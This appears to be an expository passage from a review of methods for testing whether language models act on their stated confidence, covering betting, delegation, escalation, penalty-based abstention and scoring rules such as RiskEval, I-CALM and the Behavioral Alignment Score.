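A tester also needs trials on which the model can't decline, to learn how it would do on questions it would otherwise decline. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, the monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they had to take. Without the compulsory tests, nobody could have known how the monkeys would have done on the tests they avoided.

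The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* points out that the opportunity to decline can come before, during or after the test. A model that chooses before answering is judging whether it could answer correctly, while one that chooses afterwards is judging whether a particular answer is correct.

Researchers who study people have mostly used the later moment. In post-decision wagering, a person makes a decision and then bets on being right. *Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) describes this as a method for measuring awareness. If people do better than chance but bet no more on their right decisions than on their wrong ones, the reasoning goes, they aren't aware that the decisions are right. The review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* lists the advantages the method's inventors claimed, including that people like winning money and find betting more natural than rating their own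 experience.

The main objection is that people may weigh losses more heavily than gains. At even odds, someone who maximises average winnings should place the larger of two bets whenever the chance of being right is above one-half, however large that bet is. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, had 13 people judge whether a briefly shown string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a larger sum on their judgement. The larger sum varied from £1 to £10. As it rose, people chose it less often after correct judgements, although they were no worse at recognising words. In the model that best fitted their bets, losses counted on average 2.74 times as much as gains. If value were otherwise proportional to the amount of money, this weighting would raise the chance of being right needed to justify the larger bet from 0.5 to 0.73.

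Raising the bet from £1 to £10 also made the bets less informative when the words were hardest to see. Fleming and Dolan's measure of how well bets separated right judgements from wrong ones fell from 0.91 to 0.50. An experimenter who looked only at the bets could have concluded that people had become less aware of what they saw.

### Betting on a claim

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared confidence with action in seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the open models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. One of their tests used bets, so they first checked that the models could bet sensibly when they knew the odds. Each model had $100 to bet on whether a fair coin would land heads, in a market that put the probability at either 25% or 75%.

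At a price of 25%, a winning $1 bet on heads returns $4, so it is worth $2 on average. A bettor who maximises average money should stake the whole $100. The researchers also asked for bets that maximise logarithmic utility, on which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The best bet then follows the Kelly criterion, which says what share of one's money to stake on an outcome with probability p and market price m:

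share = (p − m) / (1 − m)

For the coin, this is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or a third of the money.

GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet the right amount every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral bet the right amount when maximising average money but missed by $8 to $21 under logarithmic utility. Llama always chose the right side but not the right amount, and Gemma chose the wrong side in two of the four cases. One example in the prompt for logarithmic utility mistakenly recommended betting $13.30 on tails, where the formula gives $40.

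The full test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, that opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers asked each model how confident it was that an event would happen. Separately, they showed the model the market's probability, told it to form its own estimate, and required it to bet accordingly. A model with 60% confidence should bet on the event if the market's probability is 50% and against it if the market's probability is 70%.

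No model, in any version of the test, bet on the side its confidence favoured more than 79% of the time. The GPT models often bet on the other side in most cases. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a bet of zero would have been. The bets weren't random, though, since the sides each model chose under the two kinds of utility had a correlation of around 90%.

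Showing the market price may have caused part of the mismatch, because the price is evidence about the event and a model might sensibly revise its estimate after seeing it. Moving the estimate towards the price should shrink the bet without changing its side, but when the first estimate is already close to the price, a small revision can carry it past the price and reverse the bet. This can't explain all the reversals, since models also bet against predictions they had made with high confidence.

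Stronger models in a later experiment were much more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game with hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the models gave three probability judgements and made 13 decisions. From either kind of response, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single degree of belief and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time.

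Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. The model might be told to act if the probability was above 20%, told that missing a true case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win 4 points or lose 1. All three have a break-even threshold of 20%. Weaker models often had to be more confident to act when the choice was a bet, which could reflect their attitude to risk or just the associations of the word "bet". The strongest models showed almost no difference. Smolin and Wilder's bets came without a market forecast, so the models had less reason to change their minds between reporting a belief and betting.

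*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a pilot study, used the size of a model's bet as a measure of its confidence. Three models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted whether six other models had correctly answered each of 100 maths and logic questions. In the betting version, the predicting models started with a million units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds.

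| Coins staked | Number of bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost. Overall, the predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% of the time in a version without stakes, a difference that could easily be chance.

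The large bets show little about what the three betting models knew about their own answers, because they were bets on other models, which differed widely in ability. Four of those models got at least 90% of the questions right, and the other two got 22% and 38%. Someone who always bet on the four and against the two would have been right 86% of the time without reading a question. The bettors saw results after each round, so they could learn which models were strong. Their average bankroll also grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, while their accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2%. Because they could bet more as their predictions improved, bet size and accuracy would rise together even if the bettors couldn't tell the easier predictions in a given round from the harder ones. Todasco also didn't ask the bettors to state probabilities, so the pilot can't show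 whether their bets gave any information that stated probabilities would have missed.

### Searching and standing by an answer

In their second test, Pal and colleagues asked the models 400 trivia questions and measured the models' confidence, then asked the same questions again in a new conversation. This time, the models could run a search that would reliably give the correct answer, but they were to do so only if they were unsure.

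Searching carried no penalty, so a model that maximised its accuracy would have searched every time. Only the instruction discouraged it, and models may differ in what they count as "unsure". The researchers therefore sorted each model's answers into ten groups by confidence, without setting a threshold, and calculated the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. A score of +1 means the model searched less often in each more confident group. Most scores were moderately positive. Llama's was about zero with token-probability confidence, as was Mistral's with stated confidence.

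This measure avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it ignores the size of the differences. A model could score +1 by searching on 2% of the questions in its least confident group and on slightly fewer in each more confident group. Deducting points for searches would make the choice more informative. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns nothing and a search deducts 0.2 points, searching always leaves 0.8 points. Answering from memory then gives a higher expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 80%.

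In the third test, the researchers told the model that its answer to a question was incorrect and recorded whether it kept or changed the answer. The questions covered facts, science, maths and computer code, and the results were scored in the same way as before. When the researchers measured confidence with token probabilities, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44 and Llama 0.04. The scores depended heavily on how confidence was measured. On one set of factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities and +0.64 with agreement across samples, even though its decisions to keep or change its answers were the same.

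Even a high score is ambiguous, because a model torn between several answers may well give a different one whenever it is asked again, whether or not it is challenged. A control from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) would help here. In the Second Chance Game, a model that can no longer see its earlier answer is told that the answer was wrong and has to choose another. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers after this message with how often they did so after a neutral one, which said that the earlier response had been lost in transmission. Only the difference between the two rates counts as a reaction to being told the answer was wrong.

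The game tests whether a model can predict what it would have answered, not whether it is confident in that answer. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models that made extra changes on both sets of questions that Ackerman couldn't explain by another strategy, such as picking at random. Adding the neutral message to a user-challenge test would remove the effect of asking twice, but not the tendency to agree with users. A contradiction from someone who may know better is also a fair reason to reconsider.

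### Explanations of the gap between confidence and action

Calibration was a poor predictor of consistency in Pal and colleagues' tests. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.17 across their comparisons and ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. Accuracy was a better predictor, with an average correlation of 0.51. These figures come from at most seven models, and with seven, a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The results give a tester no reason to assume that a well-calibrated model will act on its confidence, though they don't show that calibration and consistency are unrelated.

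They also compared ways of measuring confidence. Stated confidence and agreement across samples had similar calibration errors (0.127 and 0.117), but agreement matched the models' actions better (0.61 against 0.36). Some of the difference may come from the tests, because the researchers used agreement only in the user-challenge test and stated confidence only in the other two.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The methods may fail to capture the belief a model acts on, in which case the model could be more consistent than it looks. Or the model may have no fixed confidence to capture, because its behaviour is fragile and it forms a new view in each situation. They suspect both are partly true.

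Smolin and Wilder's work suggests how the second could happen even if the model is rational. They had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Decisions were also easier to predict from reports that followed the same reasoning than from reports that followed different reasoning about the same case. A model that reports its confidence in one conversation and bets in another may therefore have reached a different conclusion in each and acted sensibly on both.

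### Handing the question over

In Ackerman's other experiment, the Delegate Game, the model has a teammate and sees a record of which of 50 earlier questions the teammate got right. It then answers each new question or delegates it, and tries to maximise the number the team gets right. Delegating raises the team's expected score when the teammate is more likely to be right than the model is. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the break-even threshold is about 0.6, and the tester can change it by changing the record, without mentioning a penalty. The threshold is approximate because a question that is hard for the model may be hard for the teammate too.

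If models use their own confidence, they should tend to delegate questions that they got wrong in an earlier test. Many did, but the effect was weak. After Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to answer was never more than about 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The decision correlated more strongly with how widely a model had spread its token probabilities in the earlier test, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

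The models also relied on misleading signs. Several delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, though they were relatively good at these. Some hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and this was especially common among OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that delegated well enough to beat both always answering and always delegating, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four sets.

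*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same game, shows how the choice of score can hide what a model knows. It compared each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with its accuracy on the whole set. The first was higher for eight of 11 models on multiple-choice science questions, but for only two on short factual questions. Yet on both sets, most models' choices were related to whether they had answered correctly before the game. Some models delegated too much or too little, and others changed right answers to wrong ones during the game. The models that delegated too much also passed too often in a version without a teammate, so a low estimate of their own ability relative to the teammate's is unlikely to explain why they delegated so much.

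Ackerman also compared delegation with simpler methods. When models rated their own confidence, the ratings generally followed visible signs of difficulty more closely than delegation decisions did, and followed token probabilities less closely. In another game, models could pass or answer, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong. Their choices there also depended more on general difficulty than their choices in the Delegate Game did. This is some evidence that a well-chosen action can reveal more about what a model knows than a rating can, though token probabilities are an imperfect measure of that knowledge.

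The helper can also be a person. If a wrong action costs w and asking a person costs c, acting costs (1 − p)w on average, so acting is better when p is above 1 − c/w. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 0.75, the same as with a penalty of 3. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a loan was approved, and then either act on the prediction or escalate the case to a person. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, but the basic version included nothing about costs.

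The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half its cases. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, while Llama 3.3 70B would have escalated more than half even at 100%. The thresholds had little to do with the models' apparent estimates of their own accuracy. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy and still escalated often. When a prompt doesn't specify how bad a mistake is compared with an escalation, each model has to make that comparison itself, and the tester can't tell whether a model escalates because its confidence is low or because it tends not to act without permission.

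### Criteria for choosing a decision

Declining should carry a stated penalty so that the tester can calculate a break-even threshold. Searching or escalating without a penalty doesn't meet this condition. The offer should also add as little new evidence as possible. Market prices and users' objections can change the model's confidence in the claim, and a teammate's record requires the model to estimate the teammate's ability as well as its own.

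By these standards, whether to answer or decline under a stated penalty is usually the best decision to start with. However, Ackerman's evidence suggests that the model may decide based on how hard a question looks rather than whether it knows the answer. A tester can repeat some of the questions as a delegation game to see whether the model still relies on the same claims.

Before interpreting any choice, the tester should check that the model understands the payoffs, using events whose probability is known, such as Pal and colleagues' coin toss. The check should use the same wording and the same amount of reasoning as the test. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake cost four times as much as escalating, it made the better choice in 63.9% of cases, hardly more than the 62.0% without that information. With the same information and extended reasoning switched on, it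 made the better choice in 78.8% of cases. Ordinary software should do any adding up, because in three of Todasco's nine betting runs the models staked slightly more than they had.

Passing this check doesn't prove that a model will use its own credence when nobody supplies a probability. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations, it chose correctly almost every time the prompt included an accuracy figure. Without the figure, it chose correctly about 84% of the time and made up accuracies to use in the calculation.

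A model should report its confidence and make its choice in separate contexts, or it may choose whatever fits the number it has just written. When Pal and colleagues measured confidence by agreement across samples, they found that asking models to state their confidence after answering raised the models' consistency in the user-challenge test by 0.19. That helps someone who wants a consistent model, but it spoils a comparison between what models report and what they do.

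In separate contexts, the model may reach a different answer in each. In the Delegate Game, models gave a different answer than before on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* dealt with this by showing the model its earlier answer when asking for its confidence. For models that reason at length, the tester can also copy the conversation when the reasoning ends, then ask for the confidence in one copy and offer the choice in the other. Both responses then start from the same answer and reasoning, and neither can influence the other.

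## Setting the stakes and scoring the choices

A tester who lets a model answer or decline has to set numerical stakes and then turn the model's choices into a score. The stakes determine which credences the test can tell apart. The scoring method matters just as much, because some methods mostly reward knowledge, while others can reward a model for stating high confidence in everything.

### Ways to state the stakes

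The plainest way is to tell the model the penalty λ for a wrong answer, as in the examples so far.

Rewarding the model for declining creates the same incentive as penalizing wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for declining. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so it does better to answer when p is above t. The threshold is t itself, so the model doesn't have to calculate it from a penalty. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the equivalent penalty scheme. With t = 0.75, the scores for a right answer, declining and a wrong answer go from 1, 0.75 and 0 to 0.25, 0 and −0.75 after the subtraction, and to 1, 0 and −3 after the division.

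The tester can also state the threshold itself, as Kalai and colleagues do in their 2025 instruction, alongside the matching penalty.

| Break-even threshold | Penalty version (right / decline / wrong) | Reward version (right / decline / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 / 0 / −1 | 1 / 0.50 / 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 / 0 / −3 | 1 / 0.75 / 0 |
| 0.90 | 1 / 0 / −9 | 1 / 0.90 / 0 |
| 0.99 | 1 / 0 / −99 | 1 / 0.99 / 0 |

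Some testers combine a penalty with a reward for declining. If a right answer earns a, a wrong one loses b and declining earns g, answering pays when

p > (b + g) / (a + b)

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, use payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4, so the threshold is 1.4/2, or 0.7.

These versions set the same threshold, but a model that is told the threshold only has to compare it with its own confidence. A model that is told only the penalty must first work out the threshold, and it could get that wrong even if its credences are good. Stating the threshold is therefore better for a tester who wants to know what the model believes. But users rarely work out the threshold for a model, so stating only the penalty may be closer to ordinary use.

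Much earlier research applied penalties when scoring but left them out of the instructions. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that this makes it impossible to say which model is best, because the ranking depends on the size of the hidden penalty, with larger penalties favoring more cautious models. Exams that deduct marks for errors, such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, mention the deduction in their instructions. If the tester announces the penalty, a single model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it declines.

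### Size, ratio and number of stakes

Suppose the tester multiplies every payoff by ten, so that a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 30 and declining still earns 0. The threshold is 30/40, or 0.75, the same as with payoffs of 1, −3 and 0. The average payoff from answering is ten times what it was, but answering is still better than declining in the same cases, so a model that maximises points should make the same choices.

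If a model declines more often after the multiplication, something other than its credence is affecting its choices. It may react to large numbers, or treat each extra point as worth less than the one before. A tester can easily check for this by including some multiplied payoffs. To raise the break-even threshold, a tester has to change the ratio between the payoffs, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the threshold unchanged.

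A benchmark with one fixed penalty can't locate a switching point. The net score, an existing measure, gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. If a point-maximising model answers under this rule, its credence is above 0.5, but it could be 0.55 or 0.99. Adding penalties of 3, 9 and 99 sorts each claim into one of five ranges: below 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, 0.75 to 0.9, 0.9 to 0.99, and above 0.99. To distinguish 0.92 from 0.97, a tester needs a penalty between 9 and 99, such as 19, which puts a threshold at 0.95.

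The experimenter has to present the same claim to the model at every penalty. Using different questions at each penalty would show how often the model declines overall, but not where it switches from answering to declining on a particular claim. A single stray answer at a penalty of 99 would put the switching point at 0.99. Asking several times at each penalty makes such accidents visible but costs more. Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, with four models, 4,326 short questions and four thresholds, cost $2,778.56, which they attribute to the amount of reasoning the models did.

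### Utility, agreement and regret

The simplest score is realised utility, the average number of points the model earns. Large penalties dominate this average, so Wang and colleagues divide the points at each penalty λ by 1 + λ. At a penalty of 9, a right answer then earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. On this scale, a model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the break-even threshold, and one that declines every question scores 0.

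Utility depends on how much the model knows as well as how well it chooses. Wang and colleagues also use two scores that compare the model's choices with its stated confidence, c. Policy agreement is the share of choices that match the rule "answer if c is at least λ/(1 + λ)". Regret measures how costly the mismatches are by the model's own lights. It is zero when the choice follows the rule, and otherwise

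regret = (1 + λ) × |c − λ/(1 + λ)|

If a model states 80% confidence and answers at a penalty of 9, its regret is 10 × 0.1, or 1 point, whether or not the answer was right. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalised regret of 0.1, which is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold.

The next table shows an imaginary model's points for five claims at four penalties. A zero means that it declined.

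| Claim | True? | Stated confidence | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 9 | λ = 99 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | yes | 0.995 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| The Danube passes through ten countries | yes | 0.80 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso | yes | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | no | 0.55 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
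| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | 0.80 | −1 | −3 | −9 | 0 | −13 |
| All five | | | 0 | −1 | −8 | +1 | −8 |

The model loses 8 points overall across 20 choices, or 0.4 per choice. It follows its stated confidence in 18 of them. In the other two, it declines the Ouagadougou claim at a penalty of 1, with a regret of 0.2, and acts on the Great Wall claim at a penalty of 9, with a regret of 1. The Great Wall choice alone loses 9 points, more than the overall loss. Had the model followed its stated confidence throughout, it would have gained 1 point on the Ouagadougou claim and avoided the 9-point loss, finishing with a score of +2.

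The model stated the same confidence in the Danube and Great Wall claims, but it acted on the false claim at higher stakes than the true one. In this invented case, its actions are a worse guide to the truth than its stated confidence. With real models, either measure could be the worse guide, and we can't tell which in advance from any of these scores.

Agreement and regret need a measure of accuracy beside them, because they show only whether a model's actions match its stated confidence. A model that states 100% confidence in everything and answers every question has perfect agreement and no regret, however often it is wrong.

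### Averaging over every threshold

A score computed at four penalties depends on which four the tester picked. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) avoid this choice in *BAS* with the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages over every threshold from 0 up to 1.

Suppose an agent acts on a claim at every threshold t up to c and declines above it. At threshold t, acting earns 1 point if the claim is true and loses t/(1 − t) points if it is false. If the claim is true, the agent earns 1 point over a stretch of thresholds of length c, so its average is c. If the claim is false, the average is

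−∫₀ᶜ t/(1 − t) dt = c + ln(1 − c)

The integral follows from writing t/(1 − t) as 1/(1 − t) − 1. For c = 0.9, a true claim scores 0.90 and a false one scores 0.9 + ln 0.1, or −1.40. For c = 0.5, the scores are 0.50 and −0.19.

No other policy does better on average than switching exactly at the true probability. If the claim has a probability p of being true, the expected score is

pc + (1 − p)(c + ln(1 − c)) = c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

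Its slope with respect to c is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), which is positive when c is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when c is above p. This is because raising c a little means accepting a few more bets, which are worth accepting only while their thresholds are below p. For a claim with a probability of 0.8, switching at 0.8 earns 0.48 on average, compared with 0.42 for switching at 0.6, 0.35 at 0.95 and 0.07 at 0.99.

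So being slightly too cautious loses fewer points than being slightly too bold, and being extremely bold can lose almost any number. A false claim with c = 0.9999 scores −8.2, which cancels the points from eight true claims held with near certainty. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which uses the score to evaluate AI agents, warns that one such error can dominate the result. At c = 1 the loss is infinite, so a tester has to cap confidence below 1. A false claim at the cap loses 3.6 points if the cap is 0.99 and 5.9 if it is 0.999. In a test with real choices, the loss can't exceed the largest penalty on offer.

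Log loss, a standard score for probability forecasts, penalises a confidence of 0.1 in a true claim exactly as much as a confidence of 0.9 in a false one. Under the Behavioral Alignment Score, the underconfident agent gets 0.1 and the overconfident agent gets −1.40, because the underconfident agent has only missed some good bets. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues still found the two scores highly correlated across models, since most of the models' serious errors were overconfident.

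Averaging evenly over thresholds is also a judgement about which stakes matter. Half of the thresholds are below 0.5, where the penalty for an error is smaller than the reward for a right answer, and only 1% are above 0.99. The paper allows for other weightings in settings where safety matters more.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked twelve models for an answer and a confidence, then calculated what someone would earn by acting on that confidence at every threshold. Despite its name, the published score is therefore based on the model's stated confidence rather than its behaviour. The same formula can score a model's own choices if the tester replaces the stated confidence with the switching point. Comparing the two results would show whether the model's choices or its stated confidence were the better basis for action.

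The twelve models' stated confidence worked well on multiple-choice medical exam questions, where scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.76. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, every model scored below zero, so a user would have done better to ignore all the answers. The score also captures differences that calibration error and ranking miss. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama, which stated near certainty in more of its wrong answers, scored −2.97 to Mistral's −1.26.

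Llama's score rose to −0.25 when it had to list three possible answers with a probability for each. Rescaling its original confidence values to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions raised the score to 0.02. Llama would also have scored 0.02 by stating 19.4% confidence, its overall accuracy, on every question. The rescaling removed the overconfidence without showing that Llama's confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

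### RiskEval

In their test, RiskEval, Wang and colleagues told ten models the penalty for an error, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, so the break-even threshold ranged from 0.09 to 0.99. The models included GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Llama-4-Maverick, and versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Next that reason at length before answering. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam (hard expert questions from many fields) and GSM8K (school maths problems). For Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K, they used 128 questions at each penalty.

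Each model either answered with a numerical confidence or abstained. A separate model call extracted the decision, the confidence and the answer from the response, and another compared the answer with the correct one. The researchers never told the models the break-even threshold. They calculated it afterwards to check the choices.

The share of questions that models declined hardly changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence, its calibration and its ability to rank answers hardly changed either. Confidence should stay steady, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But the same confidence should lead to different choices at different penalties, and it mostly didn't. On the two harder sets, agreement between choices and confidence was high up to a penalty of 5 and fell sharply from 10 upwards.

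The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The last column shows the utility each model would have had if it had always acted on its stated confidence.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Policy agreement | Normalised regret | Normalised utility | Utility by rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
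| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.761 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.935 | 0.492 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The rule improved every model's utility. GPT-5-mini's rose from −0.537 to −0.087, though over all penalties the change was smaller, from −0.241 to −0.080. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had useful information about their own uncertainty but didn't act on it.

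These gains don't fully support the first half of that conclusion. Declining every question would have scored 0, which is higher than any of the ten models scored under the rule. At these penalties the threshold is at least 0.91, so a model like GPT-5-nano, whose confidence averages about 0.5, declines almost every question under the rule. Its utility improves because it stops answering, and it would have done slightly better by ignoring its confidence and declining everything. On GPQA Diamond at the same penalties, three models scored higher by following their stated confidence than they would have by declining everything, but by no more than 0.007. The possible gain was also small, since a perfect score at a penalty of 10 is only 0.09.

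The table also shows the weakness of agreement and regret as measures. Of the five models, Qwen3-Next had the highest agreement and by far the lowest regret, but the worst utility. It stated very high confidence and acted on it, but was usually wrong. GPT-5-nano, which expressed the most doubt, had the highest regret.

GPT-5-mini probably declined a fair number of questions, but about as many at low penalties as at high ones. If it had answered everything at these penalties, it would have needed to get more than a third of the questions right to score −0.537, and its other results suggest a much lower accuracy.

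On GSM8K, most models got nearly everything right and following the rule made little difference. It slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score, because the model's average stated confidence of 0.81 was too low and under the rule it would have declined questions it could answer.

The instructions may have contributed to the flat curves. Wang and colleagues asked the models for their "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring. In a second version, they also told the models to abstain if their confidence was too low. The results were nearly the same, which makes it less likely that the models simply misunderstood the instructions, although the second version still included the request for a best answer.

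### Splitting the decision into steps

A model might fail to respond to a penalty because it can't work out what an answer is worth on average. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested this explanation on older models. They varied the points for right and wrong answers to four-option questions and gave 0 for refusing:

| Points for right / wrong | Break-even threshold | Best policy for a pure guess |
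|---|---|---|
| 0 / −1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | refuse |
| 1 / −4 | 0.80 | refuse |
| 4 / −1 | 0.20 | answer |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | answer |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | answer |

In the first row, no answer can earn anything, so refusing is always at least as good, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. In the bottom rows, even a random guess is worth making, since it has a one-in-four chance of being right, but the models still refused some questions.

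The researchers then removed the questions and offered the same payoffs in a game of chance with four options. With payoffs of 0 and −1, the models now refused to gamble 93% to 99% of the time. They could reject a bad gamble on its own, but had difficulty when they also had to answer a question and judge whether the answer was right.

One model had 95% confidence in an answer that would score 1 point if right and −8 if wrong, so answering was worth 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 points on average. Its response mentioned the high confidence and the large penalty, but included no calculation and concluded that the potential loss was too great.

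The remedy that worked was splitting the task into three separate calls, in which the model answered the question, then estimated its confidence, then decided whether to give the answer. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, GPT-4o's score rose from −3.21 to −0.05, where 1 would be a perfect score. The average for six models rose from −3.47 to −1.31. (On Wang and colleagues' scale, −3.21 would be −0.36.) Listing the same three steps in a single prompt hardly helped. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also did much better with separate calls, but they, like the others, would have scored higher on GPQA by refusing every question. When the payoffs favoured guessing, separate calls lowered the average scores because the models refused questions they should have guessed on.

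Separate calls are clearly useful for building a reliable system when errors have serious consequences, but they are less useful for testing whether a model's actions reveal something its stated confidence doesn't. The last call receives a confidence figure and a set of payoffs, so its decision mostly shows whether the model can do the arithmetic. Ordinary software applying the break-even formula to the stated confidence would give much the same result.

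### Rewards for declining

I-CALM is a prompt that combines a request for a confidence figure, payoffs that include a reward for declining to answer, and five general principles, such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence. Whenever a model declines, Zong and colleagues require it to give its best guess. This second stage serves the same purpose as the compulsory trials in animal experiments.

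The score is the share of wrong answers that the model withheld, plus the share of right answers that it gave, minus 1. Withholding answers at random scores about 0, and withholding exactly the wrong ones scores 1. On PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the questions under I-CALM. It withheld 63.6% of its wrong answers and gave 80.8% of its right ones, for a score of 0.444. Keeping the same number of answers, but choosing those with the highest stated confidence, scored slightly better, at 0.482. Averaged over three models, I-CALM's score was 28.7% higher than that of the best alternative that answered the same share of questions.

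Zong and colleagues also varied the payoffs and removed parts of the prompt. They report that the reward for declining influenced the models' choices most, which is evidence that payoffs in a prompt can change what models do. Asking for a confidence figure kept the models from declining indiscriminately, and the principles helped concentrate their refusals on cases where their answers were wrong. But the principles also complicate measurement, because they give a model a reason to decline that is unrelated to the points.

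Scoring with the announced payoffs also changes how the prompts compare. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5% of the questions it answered, below the break-even threshold of 70%. It would have earned about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 it would have earned by declining every question. When plainly instructed to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29% of the questions, which Zong and colleagues consider too few, but 78% of those answers were right, and it would have earned 0.45 points per question. The summary score weighs withheld errors and retained right answers equally, whereas the payoffs penalize errors heavily, so a tester should choose between these weightings before comparing prompts.

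Kalai and colleagues found a clearer response to the stakes in their 2026 experiment. They gave SimpleQA questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and set the reward for declining to answer at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. These rewards correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. All four models declined more often as the reward rose.

Stating the scoring in the prompt also raised the models' scores. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4 went from 0.02 without the scoring to 0.22 with it, GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro from 0.43 to 0.46. The models still didn't decline enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so their switching points were too high for how often they were right.

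They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Without stated scoring, this reduced accuracy in all four models (from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5), so a developer using an ordinary accuracy test would have a reason to leave it out. With stated scoring, it improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 0, where declining has no value, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining when they disagreed.

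The contrast with RiskEval is sharpest for GPT-5-mini. In a related comparison by Kalai and colleagues, it declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt didn't mention scoring. When the instructions explained that only correct answers earned credit, it declined 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. So the model can greatly change how often it declines, though it barely did so as RiskEval's penalties rose.

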